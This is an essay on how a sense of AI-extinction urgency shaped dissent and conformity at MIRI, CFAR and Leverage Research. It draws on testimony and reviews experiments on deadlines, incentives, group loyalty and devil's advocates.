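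The written record better supports the view that MIRI had judged slowing AI down to be politically hopeless. If it had, the record should contain dated reasons that events could prove wrong, and should show MIRI changing its mind if they did. Yudkowsky gave reasons in 2022, in passages that Grace quotes. He argued that chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading group could destroy the world, five more groups would be able to. If the big companies held back, he argued, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

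MIRI wrote in 2024 that such a halt was so obviously hard to get and enforce that, until recently, it had much more hope in a technical solution. It then lost hope in the technical work, and the politics began to look easier. ChatGPT had started a wider discussion of extinction. The public responded better than MIRI had expected to an interview and a magazine article by Yudkowsky in early 2023, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still thought its new plan very unlikely to succeed. Its earlier pessimism about a halt also had some basis. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay in favour of restraint, still treats feasibility as one of the hard questions, especially between countries.

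MIRI had done little to test that pessimism. It had mostly addressed technical audiences, and was surprised when other people reacted sensibly. Grace had been explaining the danger to taxi drivers and other strangers for years and could not remember ever having trouble. A small trial before 2022 might have corrected MIRI's view, but it might also have confirmed it, since MIRI credits ChatGPT with much of the change in how people react.

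If members deferred to senior people, some would hold the official view without being able to say why. One researcher came to the field through Yudkowsky's essays in about 2011 and moved to the Bay Area in 2015. The researcher recalled believing that "we can't stop this", and that the task was therefore to prepare the ideas for a minimal AGI that could shut down AI research. The researcher now sees many flaws in this reasoning and doesn't know why it seemed right. Another commenter in that discussion arrived when the strategy was largely fixed and had not thought about it much. It had barely occurred to these people to question the strategy, so nobody needed to silence them.

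Wei Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's preference for building Friendly AI also stopped others from pursuing human enhancement, but admits he has no direct evidence. A reply suggested instead that people wrongly assumed MIRI was already working on it. The survey shows that MIRI's researchers could disagree with their leaders about the odds. An employee said in 2022 that they could choose their own research directions without Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval. But that freedom covered what each person studied, and someone could use it without ever asking whether MIRI should try to delay AI.

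Finally, MIRI may just have been slow, as most organisations are. If so, people with no deadline and no revered founder should have been equally late, and they were. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge described several routes to superhuman intelligence, including enhancing people. Wei Dai read him at college and expected whole academic disciplines to form to study which route humanity should take, but none did. Even useful discoveries can wait a long time for attention. Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

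By that standard MIRI was early, since it had worried about AI for two decades before the US Senate asked MIRI's chief executive for his probability of doom. But unlike the universities, MIRI had been hearing from Wei Dai since 2004. MIRI had a reasonable case that delay was hopeless, but it needed someone to check every few years whether that case still held. Newcomers had the least invested in the old answer, but at least some of them had arrived believing the question was settled.

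## How did the mission affect CFAR and Leverage Research?

MIRI found some of its researchers through CFAR. Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer, with nearly 2,000 attendances. Its classes taught people to think for themselves, but most of its donations came from people worried about AI, who gave largely because CFAR recruited people for MIRI and similar work. Anna Salamon, who was often in charge, has since described how her fear of AI affected the organisation.

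Leverage Research's original group broke up in 2019, after some members had come to believe in demons.

### What the danger did to people's judgement

By 2020 Salamon had spent twelve years talking to people who were starting to believe that AI might transform or end everything. Salamon (2020), in *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, wrote that coming to believe this was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People who lose their religion may briefly wonder why they should get out of bed, because their reasons were tied to God. People who started taking AI seriously wondered whether they could still buy hot cocoa, study history for fun, or be honest when a lie would be more useful.

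Some of them also stopped trusting their own judgement. Because AI mattered so much, they thought they should pick "some random person at MIRI" and assume that person knew more than they did about their own careers. Harry rules this out in his speech to Hermione, but it is an understandable reaction to his standard, because a frightened person may feel safer letting someone else decide when a mistake could mean losing everything.

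CFAR's classes could make people either more independent or less. One class taught people to notice what they really expected to happen, and taught them that they could hold beliefs on subjects where they had no credentials. In another, two people who disagreed looked for the underlying claims that divided them. These skills should have made people better at questioning a strategy. But Salamon thought the workshops also weakened habits that protect people from nonsense and rash decisions, such as distrusting ideas that seem distasteful or pursuing several goals at once. Some participants concluded that everything they did should serve a single goal. She guessed that such effects were large enough to matter but not overwhelming.

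Some months into a job as a maths tutor, she realised that she had been unconsciously prompting her students to act as if her explanations made sense. They gave the signals she rewarded, though not necessarily out of fear, and she stopped noticing that they were confused. Instructors who badly want their guests to take up work on AI could easily make the same mistake and stop noticing criticism.

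### "I was in an emergency"

Salamon said in a 2019 Q&A with readers that early CFAR had been an unusually difficult place to work. She partly blamed its hiring, because she had looked for people whose outlook nobody on the staff yet shared. She also thought staff who spent too much of the year at workshops had too little ordinary work to test whether their new habits helped. A two- or three-week summer programme for MIRI had produced good researchers but also most of the least stable people CFAR knew.

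Salamon (2025), in *What’s going on at CFAR?*, gave fear a much larger role than she had six years earlier. She wrote that she had been scared about AI all the time and had gone to workshops partly to "make progress" on it. She paid most attention to guests who might do safety research in "MIRI-ish ways", give money, or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who did research differently or knew how to make things, though they were the most likely to ask something that MIRI's researchers had not thought of. CFAR, which found people for MIRI, was less likely to invite these guests back, although nobody silenced them.

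Many staff worked more than 60 hours a week. They used CFAR's psychological techniques on one another, sometimes to help a colleague push harder on a project that the helper cared about. In an earlier announcement, *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), and the discussion below it, Salamon said she had harmed people, though mostly not ordinary workshop guests. Several had been desperate to matter to AI safety and felt their lives would be meaningless unless they stayed at CFAR, MIRI or somewhere similar, so they could not face losing jobs that most people would have left because of the pain. People that afraid of dismissal have little reason to tell their manager the plan is wrong, though Salamon does not say that this stopped them from criticising the work.

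She does say that she tried to prevent outside criticism. She had been claiming that CFAR was run in the best or most rational way, so whenever someone publicly proposed an improvement, she thought she had to adopt it, refute it, or keep such people from speaking up next time. One way to keep them from speaking up was "withholding information about our workings so folks can't critique our plans". From 2014 to 2020 she would "freak out" when a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR. She believed that many of her staff would lose heart if even a few vocal people said they were doing it wrong, and she still thinks she was right.

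Salamon's account is stronger evidence than most of the testimony from MIRI, because she is a leader describing her own conduct unflatteringly, while MIRI's junior researchers described what they feared their leaders might do. MIRI's leaders could also justify their secrecy by saying that the secrets were dangerous, whereas Salamon was protecting morale. But she wrote this while relaunching CFAR and asking for donations, which gave her some reason to draw a sharp contrast with the past. She also blames the claim to be doing what was objectively best, which a group with no deadline could also make.

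CFAR's staff did have doubts about strategy. One employee from the middle of the decade recalled colleagues saying they would have time for long-term research on rationality once they stopped scrambling to organise workshops. The employee was sceptical. Operations improved a great deal, but CFAR used the extra capacity to run more workshops, and the systematic research never appeared. The employee did not say whether anyone argued about this at the time.

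### What CFAR has changed

All of CFAR's instructors now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them and makes it easier to discuss whether CFAR should change course or close, since few of them depend on it for income or a sense of purpose. She no longer asks staff to make sacrifices because their work may help with AI. If CFAR cannot support itself this way, she plans to close it rather than return to the old terms.

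The workshops have also changed, though about two thirds of the material is old. In one popular exercise, guests switch about every ten minutes between "hero", who chooses what to work on, and "sidekick", who helps as directed. This means nobody is a sidekick for long, unlike the people who expected to find a hero and stay loyal to him.

CFAR held the first of the new workshops in November 2025 and reported in *November 2025 workshop pilot program* that it "went quite well". It held a second in early 2026 and scheduled a third to begin on 30 September. Salamon's main complaint about the old workshops was that staff had tried to do things "to" people without listening to them. After the first new workshop, she wrote that this problem "looks solved". She had felt relaxed around the guests, and one instructor had liked them for the first time instead of feeling at war with them.

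Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and was its curriculum director, said in the discussion of *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* that he would strongly discourage friends and relatives from attending the workshops. He claimed that some staff had put agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests, and he gave little weight to people's own reports that they had reformed. Salamon denied that CFAR had neglected its duty of care, and said that she had generally told participants when she hoped to recruit them. Someone who had worked on MIRI's recruitment workshops supported her. That person remembered how uncomfortable it was to have deep personal conversations with candidates and then reject them at a staff meeting, but knew of nobody the staff had exploited.

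Sabien would not give details, so readers can't check his claim. He also said that more than 95 per cent of participants had no such problem, which would make the harm hard to see in a small pilot. Even if 5 per cent of participants were affected, a workshop of 25 people would have about a 28 per cent chance of including no one affected. Favourable exit surveys from one or two workshops are therefore weak evidence against his claim.

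No independent assessment of the changes seems to exist. When CFAR made an earlier attempt to restart workshops in 2022, a commenter on *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall* complained that evidence of better safeguards "remains scant". To get better data, CFAR once began asking two friends of each participant about them before the workshop and again roughly a year later. Repeating that would help, but it would not show whether instructors feel free to criticise the organisation.

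The most useful evidence on that question is Salamon's post asking for donations, in which she told readers that Sabien opposed the relaunch, that several old friends had doubts, and that she wanted to hear from anyone who shared them. She says she would once have found this very difficult. The post does not show how she will react if a critic persuades half her staff.

### Leverage's plan

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage, published an account of her time there. The discussion on LessWrong, *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), includes a long comment from someone who had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014. The visitor confirmed much of her account and thought the rest was consistent with what they had seen. They had not come across talk of demons, and their stay was too short for them to judge the psychological effects on members.

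According to the visitor, Leverage's members planned to learn to change their own psychology, turn themselves into people like Elon Musk, and take over the world. They thought this would work because they believed Geoff Anders, the founder, was a legendary theorist whose "Connection Theory" had solved psychology. People "worked" about 80 hours a week, which members took as proof of how good Leverage's productivity coaching was. The long hours therefore counted as evidence for the theory, and an exhausted member could easily conclude that he was applying it badly. This fits Taylor's view that Leverage put people under more time pressure than MIRI did.

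Loyalty to the plan depended heavily on confidence in Anders, the founder. Members who doubted the plan had to question his gifts, and perhaps the theory they had been using to try to repair their own minds, whereas someone who doubts a research plan can usually point to a disappointing result. The visitor described power imbalances and insularity but mentioned no specific objection that Leverage's leaders had suppressed.

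There is better evidence that people outside Leverage kept quiet. The visitor had commented on Leverage anonymously for years because they feared trouble with friends who were more involved. Soon after they began to write openly, they received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who they were. The anonymous post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* observed that people who had spent time around the group knew some basic facts about it that nobody had set out publicly in one place. A newcomer without the right friends could not have learned these facts.

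The visitor gave Leverage about 9 out of 10 for how far it distorted people's sense of reality, and about 2 for what it produced. MIRI, CFAR and the other organisations the visitor had seen scored no higher than 7 for distortion, though 7 is still high. These scores are rough impressions.

Leverage Research has said that it restructured in response to the problems that led to the break-up. It introduced set working hours, clear reporting lines and a narrower focus, separated work from private life, and started to explain itself much more to outsiders. These changes came before Curzi wrote and suggest that the organisation had already recognised similar problems. The list does not show how well the changes have worked.

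### Ten interviews

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan's essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, is the most detailed comparison of these groups. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with groups in or near the rationalist community, including Leverage, and also spoke to others who remembered its early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a friend of Brennan's child, so they probably told Brennan things they would not have told a stranger. But Brennan wrote about groups that had gone badly wrong, and ten interviews can't show how common such groups are. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people and just have more interesting reasons for their dysfunction.

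Brennan found that believing the stakes were enormous made people feel both important and guilty. Members of the worst groups at Leverage felt like some of the most important people who had ever lived, so even trivial events seemed to affect the fate of humanity. One interviewee said that this gives people confidence but also makes it easy to become obsessed with whether they are bad. Many people who expected AI to cause human extinction lacked the skills to do anything about it. Some thought their depression, trauma or procrastination was stopping them from preventing it and would try anything that promised to fix them, which made a group offering to repair their minds especially attractive.

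They also distrusted ordinary experts without thinking independently. People who believe that society is badly wrong about AI have a reason to look for somebody who is right, and may then defer to that person. Taylor, whom Brennan interviewed, said that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". A patient who distrusts one doctor can ask another qualified doctor, but someone who has rejected all the usual authorities in favour of one brilliant theorist has no obvious way to find out that the theorist is mistaken.

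At Leverage this led to strange results. In an exercise called "belief reporting", members resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated might report not loving their partner and end the relationship. Researchers later came to think mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Some research groups then took the occult literally, and factions eventually fought one another with rituals.

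Brennan's interviewees did not blame this on any one person. In the worst groups, a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from her own sessions. Other groups stayed fairly normal. Groups working on practical projects, such as the cryptocurrency Reserve, generally did better than those that spent their days examining one another's minds.

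CFAR also worked on people's minds, but Brennan did not think it was nearly as dysfunctional as Leverage. CFAR mostly tested new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped those that did not seem to make people happier or better off. Salamon's later account of the staff is darker, perhaps because they spent much longer there than the volunteers.

### Benton House and the Zizians

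The same sense of mission could do people good. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he lived at Benton House, a shared house meant to attract talented young rationalists. He told Brennan that when he was tired in the morning, he reminded himself that the whole future depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned, and his mood improved, though looking back he thought nobody could live that way forever without burning out. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charities working on AI safety and global health.

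When Brennan asked former residents of Benton House about daily life there, they talked about learning to drive, finding a first programming job and playing games that tested their predictions. People from the groups that went wrong remembered endless discussions of psychology, including tense ten-hour arguments about what someone had meant by eating the last chip.

The most extreme case is the Zizians, a loose and violent fringe group linked to six deaths. Brennan thinks they acted on an obscure theory of decision-making that told them always to escalate when threatened. But she calls any account of what happened inside the group speculative, because there are no former members to ask. Brennan found the rationalist community remarkably functional on the whole, and the Zizians do not represent it.

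### Why some groups did better

Blume and the members of Leverage all believed they were helping to save the world, so that belief alone cannot explain why he recovered while some of them deteriorated. Vulnerability does not explain it either, because Blume had many problems when he arrived.

One difference was how easily people could leave. Leverage's researchers generally lived together, dated one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport, therapy and handling their post. Some felt helpless after they left. Benton House also gave people somewhere to live, but its residents learned skills that outside employers would pay for, so they needed the house less over time. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many people from such groups, told Brennan that members of the same organisation can have very different experiences, depending on whether they feel secure enough to object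 or leave. If she is right, having savings and a friend to stay with may make people more willing to dissent than reading an essay that praises dissent.

Leverage was also more isolated and secretive. Its research groups hid their work from one another, so the healthier groups could not tell the others that they were going wrong, and some grew afraid of sabotage. Other rationalists unintentionally made the isolation worse, because Leverage members who went to parties had to defend their employer instead of making small talk, and so went to fewer parties. At Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp that Brennan also studied, the leader isolated people on purpose. When a follower objected to something he had done, he would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector, who would then think everybody was on the leader's side.

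Practical work also gave people evidence that did not depend on the group's opinion, such as whether a program ran. Conversation could rarely disprove a theory about a colleague's hidden motives. Comparing Leverage's research groups helps in judging the effect of practical work, because the groups shared a founder and a mission but turned out differently. But nobody assigned members to groups at random, and steadier people may have preferred the practical projects. Leverage also disliked dismissing anyone, so it moved people who were struggling or hurting others between groups.

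A mission to save the world makes isolation and secrecy easier to justify, though both also occur in groups without one. People who work 80 hours a week have little time for outside friends, and those who think outsiders don't understand the danger have less reason to want any. The mission may therefore cause most of its harm indirectly, by leading people to give up the friends, money and outside work that would have let them disagree.

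Practical work offers only limited protection, however, because a group can be happy and busy, and get feedback from its work every day, without ever examining its strategy. Blume could tell from his programs whether he was learning to code, but not whether more programmers would make AI safer. CFAR's volunteers could report that a technique had helped them, but they couldn't see whether recruiting for MIRI was a good idea.

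Brennan's recommendations mostly follow from these differences. She advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, have several groups of friends, and do things they can visibly fail at. Before accepting what everyone around them believes, they should check the argument themselves or discuss it with someone they didn't meet through the group. They should also be wary of demanding groups if they have nowhere else to go. Brennan asks other rationalists to stay in touch with friends in troubled groups without making them defend those groups, and to be honest with newcomers about their chances of getting a job in AI safety. CFAR's part-time staffing and Leverage's separation of work from private life are consistent with this advice, though nobody has tested whether it works.

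Brennan advises people to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, especially if it concludes that something matters so much that nothing else does. This is harder for the community to accept than the other recommendations, because many rationalists came to fear AI through roughly this kind of reasoning, and Brennan credits them with having warned about it early. They could keep the belief and still follow the advice when acting on it, by refusing to give up sleep, savings or outside friends because of the argument alone.

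## What have experiments found about deadlines, stakes and conformity?

A researcher who kept a doubt to herself at MIRI cannot know whether she would have spoken up if AGI had seemed fifty years away. Testimony rarely separates the effects of deadlines, stakes and attachment to the group, because many people at MIRI and CFAR felt short of time, thought the stakes enormous and cared a great deal about the organisation, all at once. Psychologists can come closer to separating them by giving some groups a tight deadline and others plenty of time, then comparing how the groups treat a dissenter. They can also vary how much people gain by being right, or how they think about their group.

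### Deadlines

In 1991 the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster published experiments on how groups react to a member who disagrees. In one, groups of Israeli scouts had to agree on where to camp, and someone secretly working with the experimenters argued against the others' choice. The scouts rejected this dissenter more strongly when the deadline was near. Unpleasant noise had a similar effect on groups, which suggests that a deadline matters partly because it makes people want the discussion to end.

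The scouts' reactions show how a group can turn on a dissenter, but they don't show whether a deadline makes people hide their doubts, because the dissenter had been instructed to object. Someone who expects that reaction does have a reason to keep quiet. The scouts may have been reasonable, though. A group can't easily deal with an objection raised just before it has to decide, and its members may fairly resent a person who could have spoken sooner. That defence is weaker for a group that expects AGI in fifteen years, because it has time to consider an objection even if its members feel they have none.

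For *Motivated cognition and group interaction* (1999), De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues filmed groups of four undergraduates playing a company committee that had to divide a sum of money among deserving employees. Independent observers classified what the students said and did. In the first study, some groups worked under time pressure. Those groups kept more to the task, and less of their behaviour was friendly, such as joking or offering support.

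De Grada and colleagues found pressure to agree in their second study, which had no deadline. They compared groups of people who generally like definite answers with groups of people who don't. Those who liked definite answers put more pressure on one another to conform and shared the talking less equally. The paper is therefore direct evidence that this temperament encourages conformity, but only indirect evidence that deadlines do. Temperament also influences who joins a group, so an organisation that teaches people to think in probabilities might attract those who are comfortable without a definite answer, and they might withstand a deadline better than most.

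*Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure*, by Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that deadlines affect who has influence. One experiment put some groups under time pressure and then mapped the relations among their members. In the hurried groups, participation and prestige were more unequal, and members thought the most central people had more say over the decision. Another experiment compared temperaments and found that domineering members held the floor more in groups of people who liked definite answers.

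A hurried group that listens mainly to one person loses little if that person knows the most, but much more if a quiet member has noticed a flaw in the plan.

### Seizing and freezing

In *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, Kruglanski (2004) points out that people could always look for more information before making up their minds, but they have to act, so at some point they must stop and treat the question as settled. He calls the wish to reach that point the need for closure, and defines it as a desire for "any firm answer as compared to confusion and/or ambiguity". This need varies from person to person, and circumstances can increase it in anyone.

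In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster described two tendencies that follow from this need. People tend to "seize" on early evidence to get an answer as soon as possible, then "freeze" to keep that answer, resisting whatever might reopen the question.

Suppose a research team has until Friday to choose among three projects. On Monday a respected member makes a good case for one of them. Colleagues who are anxious to settle the matter accept the case sooner than they otherwise would and stop comparing that project with the other two. On Wednesday somebody points out a flaw. This would have helped them choose on Monday, but now it threatens an answer they already have, so they get irritated with the person who raised it, much as the scouts did.

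On this theory, hurry should make newcomers without an opinion easy to persuade, because they would rather have any answer than none, but make established members who have already formed an opinion harder to persuade. An organisation in a hurry could therefore recruit quickly and still find it very difficult to change its plan.

Kruglanski also distinguishes wanting any answer from wanting a particular one. For example, a MIRI researcher might support a plan because she can't bear to be without one, in which case she would have been just as content with a different plan if she had heard it first. That would not be true if she supported the plan because it was Yudkowsky's. Deadlines mainly strengthen the desire for any answer, so loyalty to a leader needs a separate explanation.

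The theory gives no simple prediction for people who fear extinction. Kruglanski thinks people can often reopen a question when they notice how serious a mistake could be. People should want an answer soon if AGI is near, but they should also want to check it if a wrong answer could kill everyone. How they behave may depend on whether the deadline or the possibility of error is more vivid to them, and an organisation's leaders can influence that by what they talk about.

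*Groups as epistemic providers* (2006), a review by Kruglanski and colleagues, reports laboratory and field evidence that when the need for closure is high, groups press for uniform opinions, encourage autocratic leaders, reject dissenters and resist change. Kruglanski helped to carry out all the experiments described so far, and they do not seem to have had a large independent replication. They give good reason to expect that deadlines make dissent less welcome, but they don't establish how large the effect is.

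### When being right matters more

Psychologists have tested whether people who care about getting the right answer will resist a group that is wrong, using versions of an experiment that Solomon Asch devised in the 1950s. A volunteer joins a group and says aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The other members work for the experimenter, and on some trials they all give the same wrong answer before the volunteer's turn. Asch's 123 volunteers answered wrongly on 36.8 per cent of those trials. However, they gained nothing by being right, so they may have gone along with the group just to avoid the embarrassment of standing out.

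Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, had 90 participants do eyewitness tasks beside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. In one task, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes, participants saw a photograph of a person and then had to pick that person out of a line-up of four. The researchers made the tasks easy for some participants and hard for others. To raise the stakes, they also promised some participants $20 for scoring in the top 12 per cent.

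On the easy version, people with no prize to win conformed about as often as Asch's volunteers had, and the prize cut conformity by roughly half, to 15 per cent. On the hard version, people who could win money conformed more than those who couldn't. Franzen and Mader point out in *The power of social influence* (2023) that the sample was small. The 90 participants were spread over four conditions, with only about 22 in each, so the increase might be due to chance. But Baron and colleagues found again in a second study that incentives increased conformity on a hard task, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

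The reversal makes sense if people follow a group for two reasons. Sometimes they know the answer but don't want to look odd, and a reward for accuracy gives them a reason to give the right answer anyway. At other times they are unsure and think the others may have seen something they missed, so the more they want to be right, the more they rely on the others.

Choosing a strategy for making AI safe is much more like the hard task than the easy one, because researchers have no agreed method and may not learn for many years whether they chose well. Someone who believes that everything depends on the choice, and who doubts her own judgement, may adopt the view of the people she most respects, even if she isn't afraid of anyone. The people who told Salamon they should let somebody at MIRI decide about their careers seem to have reasoned this way.

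This kind of deference can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question has two possible answers and that everyone has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right one. If two colleagues working independently both reach the opposite answer to hers, there is a 60 per cent chance that they are right, so she should switch. If ten do so, the chance is over 97 per cent. But if nine of the ten copied the tenth, she is facing a single opinion, which is no more likely to be right than her own. If she does not know that they copied, she will be almost certain of an answer that has only a 50 per cent chance of being right, and caring more about the outcome will only make her more willing to defer.

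The comparison with the eyewitness tasks is imperfect because participants could not look at the photograph again, so they could do little about their uncertainty except listen to the others. Someone with doubts about a research plan can read more, run a test or consult an outsider, and people who care more about the outcome may do more of this. High stakes should therefore increase conformity mostly among people who cannot improve their own judgement, or who think they can't. This describes a junior researcher who may not know what her colleagues are working on much better than it describes the director.

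### Payment for correct answers in Bern

Franzen and Mader repeated Asch's experiment in 2021 with 210 people, most of them students, recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each participant judged ten sets of lines alongside five confederates, who gave a wrong answer on six of the sets. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for taking part. About half, chosen at random, also earned one franc for each correct answer.

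Without the extra payment, volunteers answered wrongly on 33 per cent of the six trials, close to Asch's figure from some seventy years earlier. When they could earn a franc for each correct answer, they still agreed with strangers' wrong judgements of a line's length on 25 per cent. The payment reduced the average number of wrong answers from 1.97 to 1.47, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a small effect.

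Franzen and Mader write that their result casts doubt on earlier findings that payment makes people conform more. But Baron and colleagues had also found that payment reduces conformity on easy tasks, and comparing lines is usually easy, so the two results don't really conflict. Some of the lines in the Bern experiment were close in length, but no volunteers judged them without a group, so it is unclear how hard they were or how many mistakes came from misjudging the lines rather than conforming. The experiment did not test a problem as hard as choosing a research strategy.

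The other experiments with payment that Franzen and Mader summarise had conflicting results. In one, 391 people answered 60 trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and they chose that answer more often when a correct response earned them money. In another, on predicting share prices, individual rewards reduced conformity. Researchers who compared individual with shared rewards found that individual rewards increased conformity in an estimation task but removed it in a line-judging task, although only ten people in the line-judging task were in the relevant condition.

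Considering the group's answers in the trivia experiment may have been good judgement, because popular answers to trivia questions are often correct and participants who wanted the money had reason to use them. Experimenters can call following the group an error only when they know the group is wrong, and nobody knows whether a group is wrong about strategy until much later.

Franzen and Mader also asked the same volunteers questions with no correct answer, about whether various groups in Switzerland should have more power or freedom. The confederates answered yes in some sessions and no in others. When they said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of volunteers agreed, compared with 29 per cent when they said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over five such questions. If nobody deliberately went against the group, that gap is the share of people who would have given whichever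 answer the others gave. But the volunteers were answering aloud, and nobody checked whether they still held that opinion the next day. Many may also have thought little about these questions before, while people at MIRI had often thought about AI for years.

In Bern, volunteers who did better on a short test of reasoning did not conform significantly less, so intelligence may not protect rationalists from conformity. Volunteers with higher self-esteem did not conform significantly less either. Only openness to new experience was associated with less conformity, and because the researchers measured it with just two questions, they want the result replicated before anyone relies on it.

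Asch's basic finding has held up. Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 133 such studies from 17 countries found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in more collectivist countries. The studies closest to Asch's procedure had an average error rate of 25 per cent. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two recent attempts, the one in Bern and one in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Both succeeded, and in the second, students followed the group on 35.4 per cent of the trials. The effect of high stakes on hard problems matters more for AI strategy, but the evidence for it is far thinner.

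High stakes can also frighten people, and fear may have its own effect on conformity. In a 1966 experiment by John Darley, people who were expecting electric shocks conformed more. A bonus for accuracy raises the stakes without frightening anyone, so we may learn little from the paid experiments about people who fear extinction.

### Members who care about the group

Unlike the scouts and the volunteers in Bern, people who take heroic responsibility for preventing a catastrophe have a special reason to object for the group's sake. A theory by the psychologist Dominic Packer fits them better. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), he accepts that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than others do, but argues that they will challenge a norm if they come to think it is harming the group. He distinguishes this dissent from disengagement,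 in which people stop following a norm because they no longer care much about the group.

*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies of dissent within groups. In the first, people recalled disagreeing with a group they belonged to, and the strongly committed ones said they had done it for the group's benefit. People may flatter themselves when they explain their own past behaviour, so the later experiments are more useful. In these, some members were asked to think about how a norm could harm the group, and others about how it could harm individuals. Strongly committed members were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals.

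An earlier paper by Packer, on the publication list of his Group Processes Lab, similarly reports that strongly committed members spoke up about a problem that affected the whole group, while weakly committed members stayed silent.

These results support the hopeful view of heroic responsibility, but only for committed members who have noticed the harm. Packer and Chasteen prompted people in their experiments to think about the harm. At an organisation whose leaders seem sure of the plan, nobody may provide that prompt, and the theory predicts that the most committed people will then conform the most. The contrast between harm to the group and harm to individuals is also troubling for such organisations. The contractor who kept quiet about a manager's temper at MIRI had seen harm to people but did not think of it as harm to the mission.

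A short horizon could make it harder to think about such harm. According to *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions*, committed members are torn between keeping the group stable now and improving it in the long run. In two experiments, researchers prompted participants to think either abstractly, which tends to favour long-term goals, or concretely. Among those thinking abstractly, strongly committed members were more willing to dissent than weakly committed ones. Someone rushing to finish this week's work is likely to be thinking concretely, but people who worry about extinction also think a lot about the distant future, so it is hard to say whether this effect would make them more or less willing to dissent.

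A group can also tell its members that it values independence, as Yudkowsky did in his essays. *The Impact of Individualist and Collectivist Group Norms* tested how this affects opinions of dissenters in two experiments, with 113 and 87 participants. When the group's norms favoured acting as a collective, participants thought better of a member who agreed with the group than of one who dissented. Among strongly committed participants, this preference was weaker when the norms favoured individuality. This is modest support for telling people to think for themselves, though the experiments don't show whether doing so makes anyone more likely to dissent.

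In five experiments, people felt rejected when their group responded angrily to their opinion and accepted when it responded happily. After an angry response, whether they gave in or left depended on whether they had another group to join. This fits what happened at Leverage, where leaving was hard. A leader who sees little open disagreement may therefore have silenced some critics and driven others away.

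### Appointed critics and sincere ones

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has studied dissent for decades, doubts that a devil's advocate works as well as real disagreement. An organisation worried about conformity can ask someone to take this role and argue against its plan, which seems to provide criticism without requiring anyone to be brave.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes how she and her colleagues compared sincere dissent with dissent requested by the experimenter. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They read arguments that they believed came from others in their group, but the researchers had written them all. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some versions, another person argued for a high sum. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion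 or that the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

The wording never changed, so any difference between the two had to come from whether participants believed the critic was sincere. The appointed critic mostly prompted people to think of more support for what they already believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then examined the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than the devil's advocate whether participants knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the advocate rejected it, or didn't know the advocate's opinion. It therefore seems to have mattered that the critic had chosen to make the argument,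 since believing it was not enough.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people find it stimulating to face someone who really believes something different, and that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending. She also said that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one person who challenges it can free others to say what they think, even if that person is wrong. An institute therefore has a reason to let a colleague finish a poor objection, since someone else in the room may have a better one.

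Appointed critics can be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no obvious solution, which is closer to choosing a strategy than judging compensation is. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and then debate the two plans. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to finish their plans. The study compared two kinds of organised dissent, so it does not show that either is better than an ordinary discussion.

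The extra time would put off a group in a hurry, although bad assumptions could waste its next five years. Nemeth's results suggest that such a group should first look for someone who sincerely doubts the plan, and invite an outsider if nobody inside does. Wei Dai had been offering MIRI that kind of criticism for free for years. If staff are afraid to speak up, a devil's advocate may still help by raising an objection that someone else in the room holds. Nemeth's participants had no boss to fear, so her experiments could not measure that benefit.

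### From the laboratory to a research institute

The sessions in Bern took about 40 minutes, and a wrong answer cost a volunteer at most one franc. Volunteers could leave afterwards and never see each other again. A researcher at MIRI might have to face the same colleagues for years, at work and sometimes at home, and might believe that a mistake could contribute to the deaths of everyone she knows.

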